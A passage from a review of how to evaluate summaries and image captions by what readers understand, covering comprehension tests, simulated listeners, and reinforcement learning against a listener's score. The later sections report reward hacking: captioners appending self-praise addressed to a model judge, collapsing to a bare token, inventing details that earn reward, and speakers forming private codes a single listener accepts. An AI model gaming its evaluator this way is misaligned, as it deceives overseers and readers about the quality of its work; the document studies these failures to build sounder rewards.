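Guo and colleagues write in their discussion that people also remembered more from the human summaries, but they found no significant difference in recall. Their recall score is also doubtful, because it counts the words that a reader's notes share with the summary. The questions may have favoured the human summaries too. A language model, LLaMA-3, wrote the questions, and Guo and colleagues do not say whether it worked from the abstract or the human summary.

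Better ratings did go with better comprehension, but only slightly. Guo and colleagues estimated how much a reader's accuracy rose, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a rating or an automatic score was one standard deviation higher. They allowed for differences between readers and between abstracts, and used the 459 sets of responses that passed an attention check and took neither very little nor very much time:

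| Rating or automatic score | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness, rated by the reader | 0.048 |
| Background, rated by the reader | 0.045 |
| Coherence, rated by the reader | 0.040 |
| Informativeness, rated by the reader | 0.039 |
| Simplicity, rated by the reader | 0.037 |
| QAEval | 0.039 |
| BERTScore | 0.011 |
| BLEU | 0.007 |
| ROUGE | −0.001 |

With three questions per summary, a change of 0.048 amounts to one extra correct answer for every seven summaries. QAEval, which uses a simulated listener, predicted readers' comprehension scores about as well as their own ratings did. Of the ten automatic scores, only QAEval had a statistically significant link to comprehension in this filtered set. In the full set, BERTScore and ROUGE also had weak but significant links.

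Guo and colleagues measured readers' ratings, readers' comprehension and a simulated listener's accuracy on the same texts, but they don't report how closely the listener's scores matched the ratings. Deutsch and colleagues compared QAEval with experts' ratings of how well summaries met a need for information, and found much closer agreement on whole systems than on single summaries. However, their raters were experts rather than ordinary readers, and the study didn't test what the raters had understood. Neither study examined the texts on which the listener and the raters disagreed. Doing so would help to show whether the listener's scores or the ratings better predict what readers learn.

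Readability formulas would have given the wrong answer about these summaries. Three common formulas, which use features such as sentence length and syllable count, rated all the GPT-4 summaries as easier than the human ones. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight such formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 science summaries were to read. The most popular formula, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, had a correlation of only 0.16 with those ratings, while five language models reached between 0.45 and 0.56. Language models therefore predict how easy a text will seem better than the formula does, but Guo and colleagues' results show that people can find two texts equally easy and learn more from one of them.

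Model-written summaries don't always reduce comprehension. SciCommBites, a website about research on science communication, describes a study in which readers of AI summaries scored higher on quizzes than other readers did. They also rated the scientists as more trustworthy but slightly less intelligent. In that study, clearer writing improved both the judgements and the scores.

### When both averages rise

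Average ratings and average learning can rise together even if the people who give the highest ratings are not the ones who learn most. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) found this among 50 readers with no medical training. Each person first read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions and then read a summary that a language model had tailored to that conversation.

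The average comprehension score rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the tailored ones. Of the 50 readers, 27 scored higher with the tailored summaries and 13 scored lower. All nine quality ratings also rose, by between 0.17 and 0.45 on a five-point scale. But across readers, ratings and comprehension were almost uncorrelated (between −0.08 and 0.08).

This may be partly because people use rating scales differently. A generous reader may give nearly every summary a 5, while a critical reader gives a 3 and learns just as much. Many readers also had perfect comprehension scores with the tailored summaries, which makes a correlation harder to detect. With only 50 people, a measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value from about −0.20 to 0.35, so the result doesn't contradict the weak positive link in Guo and colleagues' larger data set.

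It is also unclear how much the tailoring helped. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have raised the later scores. The conversation may also have taught people something before they read the tailored summary. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions differed in length and writing style.

People who think they know a subject may read less carefully. In Guo and colleagues' study, self-described experts answered questions least accurately and tended to spend less time on the task. In Chan and colleagues' study, people who knew more about a topic scored lower with the expert summaries, though the study tested many links and this one may be due to chance.

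### Easier because something is missing

A writer can make a text easier by deleting the difficult parts. Readers who never see the original may rate the result highly without knowing what was removed. Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, measured this loss with questions about the original text. They took 60 paragraphs from *Guardian* articles, each with three questions that existing research had shown to be hard to guess. They tested the originals, versions simplified by human editors, and the output of nine automatic systems.

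The readers were 112 native speakers of English, and one person answered each question for each version. The wrong options ranged from a plausible misreading of the passage to an answer unrelated to it. A further option let readers reply that the passage didn't support the question or any of the answers. The results for six of the eleven versions were as follows:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Not supported by the passage |
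|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Simplified by human editors | 77.2% | 8.3% | 14.4% |
| MUSS, trained on paired texts | 76.1% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| ChatGPT | 74.4% | 10.6% | 15.0% |
| ControlSup, aimed at US grade 5 | 67.8% | 15.0% | 17.2% |
| Keep It Simple | 20.5% | 15.0% | 64.4% |

Keep It Simple (KIS) cut the passages from an average of 137 words to 74, and readers could answer only a fifth of the questions. With ControlSup, readers abstained only slightly more often than with the original passages, but they gave noticeably more wrong answers, mostly the plausible misreading. These readers didn't know they had missed anything, so helpfulness ratings would probably not have revealed the problem.

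Agrawal and Carpuat emphasise that readers found at least 14% of the questions unsupported by even the best system's text. But readers said this just as often about the human editors' versions, and almost as often about the originals, so the best systems lost little of what these questions tested. MUSS and ChatGPT differ by only three of the 180 questions, so their order means little. The systems are also several years old. Native speakers had no trouble with the originals, so the study can't show whether simplification helps people who need it.

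Agrawal and Carpuat also gave the questions to UnifiedQA, a model that served as a simulated listener. Its ranking of the nine systems correlated with the readers' ranking at 0.84, or 0.74 without KIS, though it couldn't separate systems of similar quality. QAFactEval's correlation was at most 0.40. A major difference is that UnifiedQA answered questions about the original paragraphs, while QAFactEval's questions come from the candidate text and so miss deletions.

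### What raters can judge

Whether raters have seen the source affects which faults they can notice. This is especially clear with image descriptions, because a rater either has or hasn't seen the picture. In *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations* (Levinboim, Thapliyal and colleagues, 2019), volunteers looked at photographs and judged whether each machine-written caption was good. For one photograph, "this is a picture of a yacht" averaged 0.75, where 1 means that everyone approved. "The yacht is a great place to take a rest" averaged 0.875, although it adds only an opinion. The gap is only about one rater, but it shows how easily people who can see the yacht accept a caption that barely describes it.

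Levinboim and colleagues then had trained raters judge separately whether a caption was correct and whether it would help someone who couldn't see the image. "Person in a sport event" may be correct but gives them very little information. "Ice hockey player celebrates his goal against sports team" is far more useful. "A view of the game from my living room" may also be correct, but it is mostly about where the photographer was.

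Hiding the image from raters causes the opposite problem, because they can't tell whether a vivid description is false. In *ContextRef*, by Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), sighted people rated 204 image descriptions from Wikipedia before and after seeing each image. Automatic scores that compare a description with its image agreed better with the later ratings, mainly because of descriptions that raters had marked as inaccurate. Blind readers can't check a description against the image either, so they may find a false one very helpful.

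### The same picture in two articles

In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) asked blind and low-vision people what makes a description useful. They placed each of 18 images in different Wikipedia articles. One picture of a church, for example, appeared with the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Sighted people wrote descriptions of each image in its article. Sixteen blind or low-vision people then read the articles and rated 68 of these descriptions, with four ratings for each.

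Participants rated how well they could imagine the picture, whether the description mentioned relevant details, whether it included too much irrelevant detail, and how good it was overall. Imaginability and relevance predicted the overall rating almost equally strongly, with coefficients of 0.42 and 0.44. This suggests that the article mattered, since imaginability should otherwise have been enough to predict the rating.

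One image shows a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in the foreground. An accurate description of the gazebo's six sides and domed roof helps someone reading an article on gazebos, but not someone reading an article on sculpture. A comprehension test would also need different questions for the two articles, such as what shape the roof is for the first and what the sculpture looks like for the second, but CaptionQA's questions don't depend on where an image appears.

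An image description also has a different purpose from a caption. *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a photograph from Wikipedia's article on bananas. The caption says that Cavendish bananas are the main commercial variety, which adds to what a sighted reader can see. The description, "Grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas", replaces the picture for someone who can't see it. Readers of the description should therefore be tested on what is in the photograph, while questions about world trade might suit the caption.

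In one study, blind and low-vision readers tended to rate longer descriptions higher, while sighted raters showed no such preference. Web guidelines often recommend short descriptions, which may reflect what sighted writers assume. However, the readers didn't answer comprehension questions, so the study doesn't show whether they learned more from the longer descriptions.

### Testing automatic scores on images

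CLIPScore is a popular way to score image descriptions automatically, without a reference text. A model called CLIP turns the image and the description into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, or 0 if the cosine is negative. In the 2022 study, Kreiss and colleagues found that CLIPScore could distinguish true descriptions from descriptions of other images, but its correlation with the overall ratings of blind and low-vision readers was only 0.08.

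They then changed the formula to take the article into account. The new score adds the description's similarity to the article and its similarity to what the image contributes beyond the article. This raised the correlation to 0.20, which is still too low to be statistically significant with 68 descriptions.

*ContextRef* tested a wider range of automatic scores and found that most of the best ones correlated at about 0.4 with people's overall ratings. It then altered the descriptions, images or articles in ten ways that should each lower the score. No method passed all ten checks.

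The table shows how often an altered example received a lower score than the original, before and after extra training on such examples and on human ratings. CLIP here means the version that includes the article. Frozen scores a description by how probable a language model considers it, given the image and article:

| Alteration | CLIP, before | CLIP, after | Frozen, before | Frozen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
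| Description of another image | 100% | 100% | 67% | 69% |
| Words in random order | 68% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| A different article | 44% | 49% | 59% | 66% |
| Irrelevant sentence at the end | 81% | 100% | 2% | 20% |
| Whole description repeated | 66% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Frozen's scores correlated comparatively well with human ratings, but they never dropped when a description was repeated. The second copy is easy to predict from the first, which raises the average probability of the words. Ordinary Wikipedia descriptions rarely contain a full repetition, so correlations with ratings of those descriptions couldn't reveal this fault.

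Even after training, CLIP still did poorly when the article was changed, giving a lower score in about half of these cases, which is no better than chance. Kreiss and colleagues suggest that handling context well may need more fundamental changes to the methods. A comprehension test can include the context more directly, because an evaluator can choose questions that a reader of that article would ask.

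### Letting readers choose the questions

If experts or language models write all the questions, a high score may show only that the text conveyed what the question writers considered important. Even experts disagree about what is important. In Chan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote ten questions about each review, and three medical annotators chose the best ones. On the ten reviews that all three annotated, their choices overlapped by 41% (the questions chosen in common divided by all the questions chosen). Two people who each picked four of ten questions at random would overlap by about 27% on average.

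Evaluators can instead collect readers' questions before showing them the text. They can describe a situation, such as a changed hospital appointment, and ask people to write down what they want to know. For an image, they can show the surrounding article and ask what readers want to know about the missing picture.

Another way is to ask people what they didn't understand. Asthana, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Targeted Concept Simplification for Domain-Specific Texts*, showed people 900 definitions from Wikipedia and asked what made each one difficult and what a tutor should change. Among the definitions that people found difficult, 52% contained an unfamiliar concept. In 28% of these cases people asked for help with a concept, and in 17% for an example or an analogy. People often wanted more detail about the concept, so a system that deleted the hard term would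 have removed what they wanted explained.

Conversations with a chatbot also provide real questions. Chan and colleagues used their readers' questions to test summaries that several language models wrote afterwards. GPT-5.2's summaries covered about 43% of the questions when the model had no information about the reader, and about 56% when it had a profile of the reader's background and interests.

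With the profile, GPT-5.2 also added more explanations that five retrieved excerpts from the medical literature didn't support. The share of supported explanations fell from 64% to 51%. Some unsupported explanations may still be true, because five excerpts can't cover everything. But an evaluator who rewards a system for answering readers' questions also has to check whether the answers are right.

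Once an evaluator has collected the questions, different readers should take the test, since people who have just asked about breakfast will look for breakfast in the notice. The evaluator can weight each question by how many people asked it. If *w*ᵢ people asked question *i*, and a share *a*ᵢ of the test readers answered it correctly, then:

Score = Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Suppose 40 patients who know only that the clinic has moved their blood test each write down one question. The shares of correct answers come from the mistranslated notice, which says "not before eating":

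| Question | Patients who asked it | Correct with the mistranslated notice |
|---|---|---|
| May I have breakfast first? | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| When should I come instead? | 10 | 10 of 10 |
| On which day is the clinic closed? | 2 | 10 of 10 |
| May I choose a different day? | 8 | The source does not say |

For the three questions that the source answers, the weighted score is (2 + 10 + 2)/32, or 44%. The unweighted average was 70% because it gave equal weight to the question most patients cared about and the one hardly anybody asked. The source doesn't answer the last question, so even a perfect translation would leave 8 of the 40 patients without an answer, and the hospital has to improve the original notice. An evaluator should keep the last question out of the translation's score, or a translator who invents a rule about changing appointments might look more helpful than an honest one.

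Readers also don't know everything they need to ask. A patient who has never heard of fasting before a blood test may not think to ask about breakfast. Someone with medical knowledge should add questions about mistakes that could do harm, even if no patient asked them.

### What the questions leave out

Readers can answer questions equally well about two notices even if one takes twice as long to read. Guidroz and colleagues' ratings of ease capture some of this difference, and evaluators can also time their readers. Reading time matters especially to people who use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud or shows it in braille. Sighted readers can skip a repeated sentence at a glance, but *ContextRef* points out that this is hard with a screen reader.

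Trust should be measured separately because it affects what people do with a text. Levinboim and colleagues describe earlier research in which blind and visually impaired people received captions that didn't fit the surrounding text. The participants tended to invent an explanation that connected the two, and rarely concluded that the caption was wrong, even when warned that the computer's confidence was low. Such a reader might give a false caption a high rating. An evaluator could ask how sure readers are of each answer, then compare their confidence with their accuracy to find which texts make people confidently wrong.

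Tone is harder to test with questions about facts. A letter about a serious diagnosis can convey every fact correctly and still distress the patient because it sounds cold. Only the reader can judge tone, so a rating is the right way to measure it.

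## What happens when a system is trained to raise its listener's score?

Developers can also use a listener's score to train a writing system, adjusting the system until the score rises. This is a harder test of the score than evaluation is. An ordinary text will rarely exploit the score's weaknesses by accident, but a system in training writes many thousands of texts and learns to repeat whatever raised the score, including tricks that don't help readers.

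### The training loop

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out different outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. For image captions, one round works like this:

1. The system writes several captions for the same image.
2. A simulated listener that can't see the image answers questions from each caption. The listener itself doesn't change during training.
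3. The share of correct answers becomes the caption's reward.
4. A program makes captions with above-average rewards more likely in future, and the others less likely.

Suppose four captions of the same image earn rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A common method called GRPO subtracts their mean (0.6) and divides by their standard deviation (about 0.19), which gives 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. Captions are compared within one image because some images have harder questions than others. If all four captions earn the same reward, the system learns nothing from that image. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original system, which helps keep the language natural.

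### Captions for a particular audience

Fisch, Lee and colleagues (2020) built an early version of this loop in *CapWAP*. They wanted captions that answer the questions people are likely to ask. "There is a green bus" is a normal caption, but a passenger wants to know the route and destination. One of their four question sets came from VizWiz, an app that lets visually impaired people photograph something and ask about it.

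The listener copied a phrase from the caption or abstained, and the reward was the word F₁ between its answer and the correct one. At first the captions answered so few questions that there was hardly any reward to learn from. Training therefore began with artificial captions, which another model had made by turning questions and answers into statements. In the final test, the system captioned new images without seeing the questions.

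The table compares the trained system with one that had learned only from ordinary captions. The last three columns come from human raters:

| Questions | Word F₁, ordinary | Word F₁, trained | Trained caption more informative / less informative | Trained caption at least as fluent | Trained caption at least as truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 25.2 | 33.2 | 27% / 20% | 37% | 33% |
| GQA | 11.1 | 19.8 | 31% / 20% | 30% | 57% |
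| Visual7W | 13.2 | 15.4 | 38% / 22% | 37% | 53% |
| VizWiz | 12.6 | 27.8 | 37% / 20% | 34% | 72% |

On the VQA questions, the trained captions even beat human-written captions for the same photographs, which scored 25.7. But raters found the trained captions less fluent in about two thirds of all comparisons and less truthful in about two thirds of the VQA comparisons. Fisch and colleagues point out that a reward for correct answers doesn't penalise false or irrelevant content.

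Another, cruder reward only checked whether the words of the answer appeared in the caption. On VizWiz, it raised the share of captions containing those words from 34% to 39%. But the listener's rate of exactly correct answers fell from 22% to 13.5%, which means many of the extra words were in captions that didn't make sense as answers.

### CapRL

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to a modern captioning model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A much larger model wrote five multiple-choice questions for each image. A small model then tried each question four times with the image and four times without it, shuffling the options each time. The researchers kept the questions that it usually got right with the image and usually got wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images.

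The listener was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which reads only text. It answered randomly drawn questions about the image, and the caption's reward was the fraction it answered correctly.

The researchers then used the captions to answer 11 existing sets of questions about images. Average accuracy rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, the same as with captions from a model 24 times larger. Accuracy on infographics rose from 40.2% to 64.8%, but on one set of mathematical puzzles it rose only from 22.6% to 23.4%. The listener in this test was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training, so some of the gain could come from captions that suit that particular model.

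A second test avoids this problem. Xing and colleagues used the trained captioner to describe five million images, then trained new models on the images and captions. These models answered questions by looking at images directly. In one of three set-ups, they averaged 57.1% over 12 benchmarks with a million captions from an existing dataset, DenseFusion, and 59.9% when CapRL's captions replaced the originals on the same images. The captions evidently contained information useful to models other than the listener.

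Further experiments changed one part of the method at a time, using 20,000 images and five benchmarks:

- With one question per image, average accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 48.5% for three questions and 40.6% before training. A single question can be enough because the captioner doesn't know which one the listener will get, so it has to describe the image broadly.
- With one answer per caption (*N* = 1), accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 48.4% for four. The researchers blame the listener's preference for certain option positions, which shuffling evens out only over several attempts.
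- Training on questions that the filter had rejected lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. If the listener can answer without the caption, a poor caption earns as much as a good one.

### When answering questions is the wrong reward

The same reward made captions worse when Zhang and colleagues used it for graphs of time series (measurements taken at successive times). They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with three different rewards. In the first, as in CapRL, a listener answered questions from the caption. In the second, a model judge scored the caption out of 10. In the third, their own method LineupRL, a listener had to pick the described series out of four. The same 14-billion-parameter model served as listener or judge in all three.

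They tested the captions on two collections of series, BEDTime and CaTS-Bench. For identification, two models that had taken no part in training picked the series from four, so guessing would give 0.25. Entailment is the share of reference descriptions that follow from the caption, according to another model:

| Reward | Identification, BEDTime | Identification, CaTS-Bench | Entailment, BEDTime | Entailment, CaTS-Bench |
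|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.550 | 0.751 | 0.296 | 0.352 |
| Answers to questions | 0.448 | 0.599 | 0.286 | 0.299 |
| Marks from a judge | 0.544 | 0.694 | 0.118 | 0.033 |
| Picking the series | 0.709 | 0.886 | 0.400 | 0.611 |

Training on questions lowered all four scores. The questions seem to be the main cause. A model wrote more than 95,000 of them from the graphs, and a program checked the answers against the underlying numbers. Only 28% passed, and 99.4% of those had time intervals as their answer options, as in a question about when the series reached its highest point. One caption from the resulting system mentions 21 points in time but no values.

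The researchers had told the question writer not to ask for exact values, because the graphs didn't label them. A captioner trained on such questions has little reason to mention values, even though they help a great deal in identifying a series. The comparison also favours LineupRL because it was trained on identification, but entailment and a further set of eight tests also support LineupRL. In those tests, a program forecast or reconstructed a series from its caption alone. LineupRL's captions gave lower errors than the original model's in all eight, and the question-trained captions did so in four. The experiment therefore shows the damage that narrow questions can do, but is weaker evidence of what good questions would achieve.

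### Why similar alternatives matter

When the listener has to pick out the series a caption describes, the choice of distractors matters as much as the choice of questions does when the listener has to answer them. One series in the study falls from about 68 to 16 and then recovers to about 30. The range "between 16 and 68" is enough to identify it if the other three series have values in the thousands, but if they have the same range, the caption has to describe when the fall and recovery happened.

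Zhang and colleagues therefore used similar series as distractors. When they chose distractors at random, the training score rose from 0.87 to 0.98, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But entailment, averaged over the two collections, fell from 0.51 to 0.35, and identification among similar series fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Random distractors made the task easier, so the system received higher rewards for vaguer captions.

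They also chose new distractors from the eight closest series at every step, so that a caption couldn't succeed by fitting one fixed set. Making the task harder helped only up to a point. With eight candidates instead of four, the listener made more mistakes and entailment dropped markedly. With a listener of 7 billion parameters or fewer, training no longer improved entailment.

### Captions that praise themselves

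The judge in LineupRL's comparison had instructions to put accuracy first and not to reward length. But after a system was trained on the judge's scores, 99.9% of its captions ended with a passage addressed to the judge, such as a claim that "all details are precise and complete". These passages made up 44% of the captions' characters, up from 12% before training. In LineupRL's captions, they disappeared. The judge eventually gave nearly every caption full marks, so its scores gave the system nothing more to learn from.

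Xing and colleagues had similar trouble with two judges. One gave higher scores to short captions, and training on those scores shortened the captions until the system produced only ":description". The other gave higher scores to long captions, and the system filled its captions with irrelevant text and claims about their own quality.

Flattery is harder to use to raise a listener's score than a judge's, because praise for a caption doesn't help the listener answer a question about the image. Still, training with a judge did improve the part of the time-series captions that described the series. Forecasts and reconstructions made from these captions were more accurate than those made from the original model's captions in all eight tests.

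### Writing to the expected questions

CapWAP was designed to train a captioner for the kind of question it usually gets, so that it doesn't need to see the specific question in advance. When trained on VizWiz questions, its captions scored 31.3 on new VizWiz questions, compared with 14.1 for ordinary captions. On VQA questions they scored 23.9, slightly below the ordinary captions' 25.5.

That specialisation is useful if the questions come from the people who will read the captions, but it is a fault if they merely reflect what is easy for a model to generate. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes summaries of people's profiles and activities that were rewarded according to the probability a model assigned to the correct prediction about each person. The summaries came to focus on recent activities, which determined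 most predictions, and kept only a little from the other sources.

Testing a captioner on hidden questions may not reveal the problem if they are the same kind as the training questions. In LineupRL's comparison, the listener's accuracy on questions about new graphs rose from 29% to 62%, while the captions became worse at identifying series. An evaluator needs hidden questions from a different source, preferably from readers. Using several models to write the training questions can also help. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that captions from a model trained on such questions averaged 45.9% on four benchmarks, compared with 44.1% when a single model wrote the questions.

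### Stuffing in detail

A listener's accuracy doesn't fall when a caption includes something that no question asks about, so training to raise that accuracy encourages extra detail. Some of it will be true but tedious, and some will be false. Tang and colleagues plotted the reward and the truth score of captions during training and found that the reward kept rising in the later stages while the truth score dropped markedly. They also found that the finished CapRL model had a slightly lower truth score than the model it started from, at 66.9 out of 100 compared with 67.8.

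Limiting length is the simplest defence. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which extends CapRL to video, adds a reward based on the caption's length in tokens (words or parts of words). Captions of up to 2,048 tokens get the full length reward, which then falls linearly to zero at 3,072. This prevents extreme cases but still allows captions of well over a thousand words. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a length penalty in the same kind of loop, where a model summarises what a pupil knows and a listener predicts the pupil's answers.

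A length penalty that is too strong removes useful content. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), a model summarises its own reasoning, then continues from the summary. When training included a length penalty, the median summary had 139 tokens instead of 419, and the model's accuracy fell sharply.

Checking the text against the source deals with false detail directly. Tang and colleagues split each caption into small claims, had a model check each one against the image, and added the result to the reward. They tried each half of the reward separately, on charts and on images containing text. "Answered" is the share of questions that a model answered correctly from the caption, and "true" is the score for its claims:

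| Reward | Charts, answered | Charts, true | Text, answered | Text, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Answers only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Source check only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding answers alone slightly raised the truth score for charts, so it didn't always make captions less truthful. The source check alone made captions much less informative on images containing text. A captioner can avoid false claims by saying very little. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports the same effect with judges that gave each caption a single mark. False claims fell quickly, but captions became much shorter and left out more facts.

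*ClaimDiff-RL* instead has a model compare the caption with a second caption of the same image. Wherever the two differ, the model checks the image to decide which is right. The method penalizes omissions as well as false claims. It also lowers the reward for repeated use of hedges such as "possibly", because a captioner could otherwise list every possible detail without asserting any of them.

### When invented text carries the answer

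Worse, the invented text itself may earn the reward. Suppose a summary of the hospital notice reads, "You will have a general anaesthetic, so do not eat beforehand." A listener will correctly answer that the patient may not have breakfast, even though the notice is about a blood test and mentions no anaesthetic.

*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz et al., 2026) presents this as a general argument. Many different sources lead to the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't determine what the summary should say. Rewarding a summary *z* only for how well it predicts the answer *Y* lets the system write any plausible text that points to *Y*. In the paper's setting, a model reads a long document or conversation piece by piece and updates a short summary as it goes, so an invented detail can survive into every later version.

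Their remedy rewards each word of the summary for depending on what the system has just read, which consists of the previous summary and the newest piece of text. If *h* stands for this material and *q* is a model's probability for a word given the words before it, the extra reward is the average of

log *q*(*z*ᵢ | *h*) − log *q*(*z*ᵢ | nothing)

over all the words *z*ᵢ. If "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.40 after the model reads the notice and 0.02 without it, it contributes log 20, or about 3.0. If "anaesthetic" is equally likely either way, it contributes nothing and lowers the average. However, this is a measure of probability and not of truth. An invented detail that often appears in hospital notices could become more likely once the model has read one.

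A second term applies the same subtraction to the answer, rewarding the system for summaries that make the correct answer more likely than it would be with no summary. About halfway through training, the researchers fade out both terms so that the system finishes training on the task itself.

They tested this on scientific papers, with negative marking for the questions, and on conversations in which the summary tracks what a user wants. The table shows the effect of adding each term, with false claims as a share of all the claims in the final summaries:

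| Reward | Score on papers | False claims, papers | False claims, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 54.4% | 0.65% | 7.04% |
| With the answer term | 51.5% | 0.56% | 6.48% |
| With both terms | 66.4% | 1.06% | 4.27% |

The results from the conversations fit the argument well. The full method had the lowest share of false claims. The task-only system's results show how a good training score can mislead. Its final summaries scored 8.8 out of 10 on the training task, close to the full method's 9.0, but simulated users were less satisfied with an assistant that relied on them than with one that had no summary, by 0.30 points on a ten-point scale. With the full method, satisfaction was 0.05 points higher than with no summary.

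The results for papers fit less well. Without the remedy, only about one claim in 150 was false, and the share was slightly higher with the full method. The method's large gain in score must therefore come mostly from keeping more of the useful content. A system has less room for invention with papers, which state their facts explicitly, than with users' wishes, which it often has to guess.

### Private codes and a single listener's habits

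A speaker and a listener can also succeed by using a language that nobody else understands. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* demonstrated this in 2021 with reference games about coloured shapes. A speaker described one of three pictures, and its reward depended on the probability that a listener assigned to the right one. When the speaker could use only the 15 words and symbols in the original descriptions, the training listener chose the right picture in 90% of new games, and a listener not used in training did so in 80%.

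When the speaker could choose from about 51,000 words and word parts, the training listener was right 94% of the time. The new listener was right only 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Only 1% of the speaker's output came from the vocabulary of the original descriptions. This happened because the training listener gave confident answers even to nonsense, so the speaker could find strings that happened to trigger the right answer.

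The remedy was to average the probabilities of up to 30 listeners, each trained on different data. Their probabilities are similar for ordinary descriptions but differ for nonsense. If one listener gives the target a probability of 0.98 and two others give it 0.02, the average is only 0.34, which is hardly better than guessing. With 30 listeners, the gap between training listeners and new ones shrank, and the share of output from the original vocabulary rose, but only to 48%.

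Current captioners start out writing fluent English, so an obvious code of this kind is less likely. Zhang and colleagues used no penalty for drifting from the original model, but the caption they print from LineupRL still reads as ordinary prose. A code made of ordinary words would be harder to spot. Teneggi and colleagues suspected something similar when their listener recognised a goldfinch from a description that people found ambiguous.

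A captioner can also raise one listener's score through habits that fall short of a code. It might learn which phrasing a certain model can most easily match with an option, or which facts that model will fill in from memory. The natural check is to test with listeners that took no part in training. Zhang and colleagues did this with models from two other developers, which makes their gains more convincing than those in CapRL's first test. This check can't expose a habit that all these models share, and there may be many, as Li and colleagues' finding that models resemble one another on question difficulty suggests.

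### Tests with people

Human readers are the strongest check because they don't share a model's training data or way of processing text. Of the studies that trained a system directly on a listener's answers to questions, only CapWAP had people evaluate the results. They rated how informative each caption was for a given question and answer, but didn't have to answer a question from the caption alone. The evaluations in CapRL, LineupRL, *MaxIM*, *CCCaption* and *Calibrate your listeners!* all relied on models. For *ClaimDiff-RL*, people provided accurate captions of 160 images, but a model counted the errors.

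Two studies in which the listener and writer were less closely linked did test human readers. Soós and colleagues trained a system to write news articles, using examples that simulated readers had learned from. People learned only slightly more, if at all, from its articles. Teneggi and colleagues tuned descriptions of birds to a model listener, and these helped people identify birds better overall, though not for every species.

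A direct test would give one group of readers captions from before training and another group captions from after it. Both groups would answer the same questions, taken from an independent source, and could abstain. Some questions should be about things the captions mention but the images don't show. A handful of readers would be enough to expose a private code, but a small rise in false claims is much harder to detect. If the share of correct answers fell by 0.9 points, as CapRL's truth score did, detecting the drop reliably would take tens of thousands of answers from each group.
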